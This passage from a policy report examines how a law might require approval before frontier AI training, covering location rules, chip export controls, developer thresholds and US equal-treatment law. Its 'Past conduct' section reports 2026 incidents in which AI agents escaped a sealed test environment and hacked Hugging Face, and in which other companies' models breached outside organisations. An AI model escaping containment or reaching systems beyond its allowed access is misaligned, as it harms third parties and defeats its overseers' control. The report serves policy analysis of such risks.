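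The claim about cost is weaker. Extending the rule to Ohio would cost almost nothing if nobody trains frontier models there, because nobody would apply. If a developer trains them there, approval would protect the public as much as it would in Texas. A compute threshold already exempts small developers, and Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, each once or twice a year.

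Requiring extra approval adds cost but little safety where another government has already checked the training. If Norwegian inspectors had thoroughly examined a cluster, a further inspection by American officials would mostly cause delay. This is a reason to exempt places with equivalent checks, which are not necessarily the places with few chips. A new authority with a small staff might also start where the largest clusters are, but a staff shortage would justify limiting the requirement only temporarily.

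Whether developers would move is the hardest premise to assess. Two earlier schemes and one proposal dealt with it in different ways.

### Construction permits under the Clean Air Act

The US Environmental Protection Agency sets national standards for pollutants such as ozone and fine particles, and classifies areas by whether they meet each standard. The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before building a major new source of pollution or making a major change to an existing one. The permit is harder to get in an area that fails to meet a standard, called a nonattainment area. The applicant must match the lowest emission rate achieved by similar plants, or meet a stricter rate if a state's rules require one and a plant can achieve it. It must also secure cuts from other sources that more than offset its own emissions.

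For ozone, the requirements become stricter as the air gets worse. In a "marginal" area, a plant that would emit 200 tons a year of an ozone-forming pollutant must generally secure cuts of 220 tons. In an "extreme" area, such as Los Angeles, it must secure cuts of 300 tons. The emissions level at which a plant counts as major also falls, from 100 tons a year to 10, so a plant emitting 40 tons would need this kind of permit in Los Angeles but not in a marginal area.

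Large plants in areas with clean air also need permits, but on easier terms. They must use the best available control technology, and officials may consider its cost. The largest plants therefore need a permit everywhere, and their location determines how strict it is.

The Act controls the construction of polluting plants. A data centre that builds its own gas turbines may need a permit for them, but the permit doesn't cover what the chips compute. Some of the Act's design would still work for AI training. An authority could approve a cluster before construction, when changing the building's security is cheap. It could also set a basic requirement everywhere and stricter terms in selected places, which would leave developers with less to gain from moving than if other places had no requirement.

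The method of selecting places would not carry over to AI as well. An air monitor measures harm where people breathe the air, and an area can leave the list when its readings improve. No comparable instrument could show that one city has too much AI risk and another has an acceptable amount.

The Act's history also gives some reason to expect relocation. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone (2002) found that polluting industries in nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987 relative to those in other counties. Because that figure compares two groups, it does not show how many jobs moved and how many disappeared. But it suggests that stricter local rules affected where industry grew, even though factories are much harder to move than computations.

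### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries by how far the United States trusted them with advanced AI. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The rule required a licence to send any country advanced chips or the weights of the most capable closed models (those whose weights are unpublished). According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

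The rule then relaxed the requirement for 19 listed places, including the United States, Norway and the United Kingdom. Companies based and located in these places could generally obtain chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bureau chose places that had measures against the diversion of technology and where companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The existing strict controls still applied to Macau, China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

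All other countries faced intermediate restrictions. Small orders needed no licence, up to about 1,700 advanced chips per customer a year. Larger orders counted towards a national allocation for 2025 to 2027, unless the buyer gained approved status by agreeing to security measures. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the favoured list. The exception also depended on where the parent company had its headquarters, so a developer based in Warsaw could not use it for its data centre in Berlin.

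The rule did not restrict training inside the United States, but it came close to requiring approval for some training abroad. A data-centre owner that used the exception had to certify that, without the bureau's authorisation, it would not rent a company based outside the listed places enough computing power to train a controlled model. The Californian company could therefore have trained on the Norwegian chips without asking, but for an Indian company to do the same run there, the data centre's owner would have had to get the bureau's permission. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned cloud providers that helping such a company could amount to aiding an export violation.

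The bureau expected the rule to influence where companies built large clusters, and wanted them built in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. A scheme for approving training could likewise offer easier approval in places with good security, so that any companies that relocated would have a reason to choose those places.

The rule was harder to sustain politically than to draft. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* that it would rescind the rule. Industry and US allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. The rule had required the United States to rank friendly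 countries publicly, and any approval scheme that lists favoured places would require the same.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would replace one government's ranking with an international test. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and help monitor whether countries followed them. Member countries would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply. Belfield models the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

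The agreement would make a country's chip imports conditional on compliance, and a country that lost access could regain it by complying. The agreement itself would not require anyone to approve a training run, but the domestic rules that a country needs for certification could. Belfield suggests that governments begin by requiring notice of frontier runs and a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps later require regulators to approve particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

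Regulated countries could respond to relocation by denying chips to the countries where developers move. Belfield expects that they would not tolerate a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven for AI training. Denying it chips is plausible because the companies that matter in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A haven also could not rely on a stockpile for long, since new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

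Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and ways of training with less compute. It could also seem to divide countries unfairly into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

Another weakness is that certification applies to whole countries, so careful developers in uncertified countries would lose access to chips, while careless developers in certified countries would keep it unless their own regulators intervened. The United States might not qualify. When Belfield wrote in 2024, a presidential order required developers to report very large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025 and no federal law has replaced it. Exempting the leading AI power would make the certification test hard to impose on other countries.

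### Would developers move?

Although data centres take years to build, a developer can relocate training quickly by renting chips elsewhere. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 11 minutes. Moving a half-finished run involves several times as much data, but would still take only an hour or two.

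Relocation could even leave the public less safe than no rule would. The developers with the worst security would have the most to gain from leaving. The authority would be left inspecting careful developers while the others trained in places with less oversight, where their weights might be easier to steal. Existing clusters might stay, but companies keep building new ones and could build them elsewhere, so the rule could cover a smaller share of training each year.

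US chip controls offer evidence that this happens. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but they could apparently rent them in data centres in neighbouring countries. A developer facing a six-week wait for approval would have less reason to move than these companies, which had lost access to the chips altogether.

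A country could respond by requiring its own companies to get approval wherever they train. The Californian company would then need American approval for its run in Norway. Established developers would find this rule hard to avoid, because moving a run is easy but moving a company means persuading its staff and investors to accept another country's law. The rule would not cover foreign developers, and American inspectors would need Norway's consent to enter the data centre. Developers could also try to hand the training to a company they controlled but did not formally own.

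Chip controls offer a second reply, because American export rules continue to apply to chips after they leave the country. The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

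This control depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the chips are. It adds together linked data centres that share work, and a law could count the run split between Norway and Sweden in the same way. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator also needs new authorisation if it starts using chips already in its data centre to serve a covered customer above the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule extends to a customer from elsewhere who trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

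The limit is low by the standards of frontier training. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it. An H100 is about as fast as the chip in the earlier example, so at the same efficiency those 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. For Chinese companies renting abroad, the rule therefore in effect requires prior approval for nearly all serious training, along with much other computing. However, the data centre or its supplier applies for the licence, and the government decides who may have computing power without having to consider whether a particular training run is safe.

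The same rule also now requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent. Roughly 40 countries were already subject to such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The bureau added these five because it saw a high risk of diversion there, and it can add more. A government that regulates by place may have to keep extending its list as the trade moves to other countries.

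It is uncertain whether chip controls could support a general approval scheme. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau had the authority to issue all of the new rule. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not itself an export, and had supported a bill, which has not passed, to extend its powers to remote access. The rule also does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so it would not cover a Chinese company renting chips in Texas.

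The third reply is to make market access depend on approval. A developer that trained a model in an unregulated country could not then sell it in the EU or the United States. Losing those sales would seriously hurt a company that needs revenue to pay for its cluster. It would have little effect on a developer that used the model only internally, perhaps to help build the next one, or on a state-funded project that doesn't need sales. Trade law might also restrict how a government could limit market access in this way.

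Together these replies are fairly strong for the United States as a whole, which is home to many of the leading developers, controls important chip technology and has a large market. American companies would find it difficult to escape a federal rule that covered them everywhere. But each reply works by extending the rule beyond the places where it began. None of them helps a government that wants to require approval in Texas but not in Oklahoma, because a developer that moved from Texas to Oklahoma would keep its staff, chip supply and customers.

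### The Texas pause on data centres

Texas has restricted AI infrastructure within the state since the summer of 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-centre projects seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. The same day, ERCOT stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. It also paused "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large new users. The audit would cover up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

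The 75-megawatt limit is close to the scale of frontier training. Colossus used about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips in early 2025, and at that ratio the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need 75. But the order concerns electricity, water and the effects on local communities, so officials ask who owns a project and how it will be cooled, and have no reason to ask what it will train. Under the order, a developer whose cluster already has power can start any training run.

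Ways to avoid the pause were clear within days. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not apply in about 50 Texas counties outside the ERCOT region, or to data centres that generate all their own power on site. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid the ERCOT process.

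A developer that leaves the queue could lose money. Most large projects had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt to enter the Batch Zero study, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt data centre. Under draft rules, a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remained, so it could lose $20 million or more. That might deter a speculative builder, but it matters much less to a company about to spend billions of dollars on chips, because a delay of several months could cost that company far more.

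National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that Texas had ended only a separate pause on data centre permits when reports spread in mid-November that it had lifted its freeze. On 21 September, Abbott had ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing those permits, and the agency resumed by 16 November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals. ERCOT must report by 10 December on which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero and how they would affect local communities, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss the findings on 17 December.

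## Requiring approval only of some developers

Under developer-based coverage, a covered developer must get approval wherever it trains. This requirement is harder to avoid than one based on location, because a company can move a training run to another state within hours but cannot so easily become a different company. A legislature could choose which developers to cover by any of four tests.

| Test | Whom a rule might cover | What the test is a proxy for |
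|---|---|---|
| Size | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or research spending above $1 billion | The means to train a frontier model and to pay for compliance |
| Past conduct | Developers whose models have broken into outside systems | Carelessness in future runs |
| Demonstrated capability | Developers whose last model passed a set score on a hacking test | What the next model will be able to do |
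| Designation by name | Developers that a regulator has listed after examining them | The regulator's overall judgement of risk |

### The case for covering companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) makes a detailed case for basing regulation on the developer rather than the model. It argues that the danger comes from everything a company does, and that a law triggered by a model's properties will miss much of it. A company might let a foreign government steal an algorithm that produces far more powerful models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch saboteurs. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone, for example if a company has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge.

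Their other main argument is that models change faster than companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the safety bill that California's governor vetoed that month. It is also unclear whether to count the computation used to produce synthetic training data or the parts of training that failed and had to be repeated. The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly, and legislators can follow it without understanding the latest training method. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), when progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, officials could track chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up, and could roughly predict the results.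 They lose these abilities as training methods change.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. Regulators approve each drug because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does later. Much financial regulation applies to the institution instead, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one.

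They describe a range of possible duties, from disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive, but do not say which is right or argue for prior approval. Their reasoning supports a licence for the company better than a permit for each run. If the danger lies in how a company guards its secrets, vets its staff and controls its agents, an authority should inspect those things regularly, whether or not a run is about to start. A permit for each run would also raise the question of when a changed model becomes a new one, which they want the law to avoid and which a developer that adjusts its model weekly could face every week.

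### California's doubts

A few weeks before that paper appeared, an expert group convened by California's governor had come out against most developer-based thresholds. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared four kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Example | When a developer can know the result | The group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Generic versions "generally undesirable" at present |
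| Cost | Training compute | Estimate before training | Useful as a first filter, but not alone |
| Model | Score on a test of hacking skill | After training | Promising, if people can agree on trustworthy tests |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

The group gave three reasons for its view of developer thresholds. Small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as head count. A rule based on total business size could cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

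The measures that the group found most promising cannot be applied to a model before it is trained, because it has no test scores or users yet. An authority could apply them only to the developer's previous model. The capability test does this by requiring a developer to get approval to train its next model if its last one passed a set threshold. The Center for Data Innovation has urged Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, write a definition of frontier models based on capabilities, which could provide the threshold.

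A rule based on the capabilities of a developer's earlier models would miss a newcomer that has no earlier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage companies from investigating and disclosing them. For example, a developer that expected approval to delay its next training run by six weeks might well skip testing its current model for hacking ability. The authority could run the tests itself, but it would then need another rule to decide whose models to test.

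The two papers disagree less about developer size than they seem to. The California group objected to customary measures of size that ignore the peculiarities of the AI industry. Spending on AI research avoids that objection because it excludes a carmaker's factories but captures a laboratory with few employees and many chips. DeepSeek is a harder example to answer, but it also counts against compute thresholds. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is 3.3×10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of 10^26. A threshold based on large inputs would have missed it whether the law measured dollars or operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that covering large companies may not be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier,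 and that they have no very good answer for that case.

### The $500 million line

California and Illinois both impose the heaviest duties on frontier developers based on their revenue. California's threshold is $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois uses the same threshold, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

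The revenue condition has little to do with danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) first proposed it, at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Under the version of the bill before the committee, if the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal and could not have extended the definition to those developers without new legislation.

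By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) counts only revenue from the system itself, including affiliates' earnings from it (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026, sponsor's text). It requires at least $500 million of such revenue, in addition to its $100 million test for computing costs. The bill exempts a company that provides the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, however powerful the system is.

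Two hypothetical companies show how much these details matter. Each plans the training run from the earlier example, which uses 1.2×10^26 operations and would cost about $167 million at $2 per chip-hour. One is a start-up that has raised $3 billion, sells nothing and spends $700 million a year on AI research. The other is a laboratory owned by a supermarket group with annual sales of $40 billion. The laboratory has 60 researchers and a research budget of $300 million, and it also sells nothing.

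| Company | "Large" under California and Illinois law? | Within the AI Kill Switch Act? | Within Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | No, because it has no revenue | No, because it earns nothing from the system | No, because it spends less than $1 billion |
| Supermarket group's laboratory | Yes, because the group's sales count | No, because the group earns nothing from the system | No, unless the law adds in over $700 million of AI research elsewhere in the group |

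None of the three rules covers the start-up. That may be tolerable for the state laws, which still require it to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. It would be a serious gap in a rule requiring approval before training, because a thief would want the start-up's weights as much as any other developer's, and its agents could escape from a test just as easily. The gap could also last long after the start-up began selling a product. If it launched one in February 2027 and had earned $500 million by August, neither revenue test would cover it until January 2028.

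The laboratory's case shows why the state laws count affiliates. Otherwise, a large developer could put its training into a subsidiary with no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious because there are few frontier developers, and they point to the common-control tests that banking regulators already use. But counting affiliates also means that a laboratory can become a "large" developer because of its parent's grocery sales. That is reasonable if revenue is meant to show who can afford to comply, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous the laboratory is.

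Spending is therefore the better size test for approval before training, and the law should count planned spending so that it covers new companies before they start training. A limit of $500 million would cover the start-up. Lowering the limit further would soon bring it close to the cost of a single frontier training run, making it in effect a compute threshold stated in dollars.

Any size test also assumes that the developers it exempts stay safely behind the frontier. One indication of how far behind they are is the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.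 These figures don't measure small developers directly, since companies as large as Meta and Alibaba have released open-weight models. They also can't account for unreleased models.

Even so, a lag of three to seven months limits what approval of the largest developers could achieve. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to design a weapon, holding back the leaders gives the public a few months to prepare before an exempt developer may publish something similar. Approval is more useful against an agent that escapes during training, because new capabilities usually appear first at the leading companies. Governor Gavin Newsom raised the general problem when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so.

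### Past conduct

The incidents of 2026 seem to be a more direct test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a sealed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, as Politico's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026) reported. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Models from Meta and Google also reached outside systems without authorisation that year.

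A rule covering every developer with such an incident would therefore cover four of the largest AI companies, which a size test would probably cover anyway. It would leave out the start-up, which has no record. It would also tend to miss developers of open-weight models, who may never learn what a model did after a stranger downloaded the weights. Representative Ted Lieu said in CNBC's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can find evidence of such hacking in its logs.

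ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, but if its claim is right, requiring approval only of developers that broke their promises would pick out the same companies again. To separate careful developers from careless ones, a test of conduct would have to measure something that varies among them, such as how quickly they notice a breach or whether they fix its cause.

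How a law defines an incident could also make a conduct test ineffective. A test that included the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion of structured testing might not cover the Hugging Face breach or Anthropic's breaches, all of which happened during tests.

Requiring approval only of developers with a certain number of known incidents would punish those that look for incidents and disclose them. Suppose that two developers each have ten incidents a year, and that five known incidents trigger the requirement. The first monitors its agents, discovers eight incidents and reports them all. The second barely looks and discovers two. Only the first would need approval to train. Victims will sometimes disclose incidents that a developer has missed. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. But victims can report only the attacks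 they notice, and they can't always tell whose model was responsible.

Bommasani and colleagues found that reporting can be poor even where the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and that reporting systems may work better when they protect the people who report. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and some American aviation reporting schemes offer limited immunity from enforcement. The AI Kill Switch Act would make voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines.

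An approval rule could go further and count only the incidents that a developer concealed, reported late or failed to fix. In the example, the careful developer's eight reports would no longer count against it, while the other developer's hidden incidents would count once they were discovered. This would encourage developers to report and fix incidents promptly, but the test would mostly measure honesty. A company can report every breach promptly and still be training a dangerous model. Past conduct is therefore a better basis for imposing stricter conditions on a developer that already needs approval than for deciding who needs it.

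### Designation and the MetLife case

A regulator could instead examine developers one at a time and list those that need approval. The United States has tried this with financial companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

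In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, one of the largest American insurers. It reasoned that if MetLife got into serious difficulty, firms exposed to it would lose money, and MetLife might have to sell assets quickly enough to disrupt markets. MetLife sued, and in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) a federal district court in Washington set the designation aside.

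The court objected to the council's reasoning but did not hold that MetLife was safe. The council had promised in its own guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was already in distress and denied that it had changed its approach. It also did not properly estimate how much other firms would lose. It refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although the Supreme Court had held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" had to take cost into account. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.

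Suppose a regulator wanted to designate the start-up with no revenue. If a court followed *MetLife*, the regulator would have to apply its published criteria or explain why it was departing from them. It would need evidence about this company, such as an inspection showing that an employee could copy the weights unnoticed, and would have to explain how the theft could lead to serious harm. It would also have to weigh the cost, such as the roughly $101 million wasted if a cluster of 50,000 chips sat idle for six weeks at $2 per chip-hour. It would be wise to explain why a rival with similar models and security was not on the list, since the start-up might also bring a constitutional claim that the government had singled it out.

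Estimating the harm would be the hardest part. A financial regulator can start from balance sheets, but nobody has good data on how often a stolen model leads to a catastrophe. However, the council lost largely because it had promised an analysis that it did not carry out. A new regulator could promise less, such as a reasoned judgement of a developer's security and of its last model's abilities, and then deliver it. Congress could also state in the law whether the regulator must consider cost. *MetLife* was also decided by a single district court, and other courts need not follow it.

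Existing practice falls well short of this standard. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two named Anthropic models. Decisions under export-control law are largely exempt from the kind of court review that MetLife obtained. A designation scheme for training would be open to that review unless Congress exempted it too.

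Giving proper reasons also takes time. The council spent about 17 months on the last stage of its examination of MetLife, long enough for an AI developer to train more than one generation of models. Designation works best as a supplement to a numerical test, which would cover most frontier developers automatically. The regulator could then designate a developer that the test had missed, such as the start-up.

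### Would approval protect the incumbents?

Critics of licensing often say that it protects established developers. These companies have lawyers, a security department and a history with the regulator, and they can spread the cost of an application over many models. If applying cost $20 million, it would add 12% to the cost of the start-up's $167 million run but only 0.4% to a rival's $5 billion annual budget. Incumbents also help to write the rules. Lawfare discusses a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. It lists capture by industry among the main criticisms, but argues that the best way to address this danger is to design the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency carefully.

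People who hold this view can point out that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, record that the experts have joined the industry too, with Ball now at OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, at Anthropic. The two reached different conclusions about developer thresholds before they took those jobs, so the moves are little evidence of whether either was right.

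The objection is strong against a licence that every developer needs, but much weaker when only the largest have to apply, because they then bear a burden that their smaller rivals escape. Ball and Ramakrishnan count this among the advantages of a high spending threshold. A high compute threshold has a similar effect for now, since CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that it automatically exempts developers who cannot afford the most expensive runs. That exemption may not protect small companies for long, as Mondaq reports projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A size test would continue to shield small companies after a fixed compute threshold had stopped doing so. OpenAI's endorsement also looks less suspicious because the Illinois law puts its heaviest duties on companies of OpenAI's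 size.

Some advantages for incumbents would remain. Banks and government departments might treat approval as a mark of quality and prefer approved developers to exempt ones. A start-up would face the whole burden at once when it crossed the limit, so it might slow its growth or delay a training run to stay below it. Selling itself to a large group would not avoid the burden if the law counted affiliates when applying the limit. Legislators could phase in the conditions and let exempt developers apply for approval voluntarily. They should not cap the number of approvals, because a cap would keep newcomers out however good their safeguards were.

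The legislature cannot exempt newcomers for the sake of competition and still have an authority check every frontier run. The start-up planning 1.2×10^26 operations would be a welcome competitor, but nobody outside the company has inspected its security. If approval is meant to stop theft and escapes during training, the start-up should have to apply, and the government should keep the process quick and affordable for it.

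## Equal-treatment challenges in United States law

A developer that needs approval to train while its rival does not may well sue, and its lawyers would probably begin with preclearance. Under this part of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, only certain states and counties had to get federal permission before changing any voting rule. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1966 but in 2013 struck down the formula that determined which places it covered. The 2013 reasoning mostly protects states, so a company would need other arguments, and the doctrines behind most of those let legislatures regulate some businesses and not others.

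### How preclearance worked

From the 1890s, southern states used literacy tests and similar devices to stop Black citizens from voting. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013) that lawsuits were slow and that states found new ways to discriminate as soon as courts rejected the old ones. Congress therefore required new voting rules to be checked before they took effect.

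The Voting Rights Act of 1965 covered a state or county if it used a voting test or device on 1 November 1964 and either less than half its voting-age population was registered or less than half voted in that year's presidential election. In 1965 the covered states included Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia. The Act also covered 39 counties in North Carolina and one in Arizona.

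The Act also reversed the burden of proof. In counties that were not covered, residents who thought moving a polling place was discriminatory had to sue and prove it, usually while the county used the new site. A covered county had to keep the old site until it proved to the attorney general, or to three judges in Washington, that the move had neither the purpose nor the effect of restricting the vote by race. If the attorney general did not object within 60 days, the county could go ahead.

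A covered place could "bail out" if it had not used a test to discriminate in the previous five years. Congress later replaced this condition with a broader ten-year record of compliance. Under the "bail-in" provision, a judge who finds that a state or county has violated the constitutional protections for voters can order it to seek preclearance for a period, even if the formula did not cover it. Courts did this to Arkansas and New Mexico.

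### Why the formula stood in 1966 and fell in 2013

South Carolina challenged the Act almost immediately. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld it, with only Justice Hugo Black dissenting on preclearance. The Court found the formula rational because it combined a cause of discrimination, voting tests, with its effect, low turnout. States had long used such tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and widespread exclusion was bound to lower turnout. Turnout in the covered places had been at least 12 points below the national average.

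South Carolina also objected that Congress had left out places that discriminated by other means. The Court replied that a legislature need not deal with every part of a problem in the same way, and cited *Williamson v. Lee Optical*, a case about the regulation of opticians. The Court also said that the principle of state equality governed only the terms on which states joined the Union.

Congress had meant preclearance to last five years, but it renewed the requirement in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. The 2006 renewal extended it for 25 years and kept a formula whose newest data came from 1972. Shelby County, Alabama, sued, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four.

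Chief Justice John Roberts relied on two principles from an earlier case. A law must meet a current need to justify the burdens it imposes today, and if Congress treats states differently, its choice of states must be sufficiently related to the problem. The Court found that the old formula failed on both counts. Congress had banned the tests nationwide decades earlier, and Black turnout had overtaken white turnout in five of the six states first covered. The government argued that Congress had known which places discriminated and had then written a formula to describe them. Roberts answered that the criteria themselves had to be relevant to the problem. The decision left preclearance in the Act, but without a formula it applies only to places that a court adds.

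Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that conditions had improved largely because preclearance worked. She compared ending it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Between 1982 and 2006, the Justice Department blocked more than 700 voting changes as discriminatory. The covered places had less than a quarter of the country's population but accounted for 56% of successful lawsuits under the Act's nationwide ban on discrimination. She also noted that nearly 200 jurisdictions had bailed out of preclearance, so the list of covered places had changed.

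Requiring approval for AI training would raise the same difficulty. If the developers on a list went five years without having their model weights stolen, supporters would credit the inspections and opponents would call them unnecessary. Ginsburg made the stronger argument about what the low figures proved, since a successful check removes the evidence that justified it. But comparing the covered places with those outside the formula could still have tested whether Congress had chosen the right places to cover. Congress did not use the record it had compiled in 2006 to write a new formula.

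### Does equal sovereignty protect an AI developer?

Equal sovereignty is the principle that the states have equal standing, so Congress needs a good reason to treat them differently. A developer could probably raise it in court, even though a developer is not a state. A county raised it in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), and in *Bond v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court let a private person argue that a federal law intruded on the powers of the states.

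Winning an equal-treatment challenge would be much harder. Preclearance stopped Alabama from putting its own voting laws into effect without federal approval. A federal law that required approval for AI training in Texas would restrict the computations companies could run there, but the Texas legislature would not need federal permission for anything. Texas's argument would be stronger if the law applied to AI training by the University of Texas, and stronger still if the state needed permission to change its own AI laws.

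A training law would also rest on a different power than preclearance, which enforced the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting. Congress would use its commerce power, which lets it regulate economic activity that substantially affects trade between states. Spending $167 million on a model to sell across the country easily qualifies. The Constitution requires geographic uniformity for certain taxes and for bankruptcy laws, and forbids commercial regulations that prefer one state's ports to another's, but it has no general rule that regulations of commerce must be geographically uniform.

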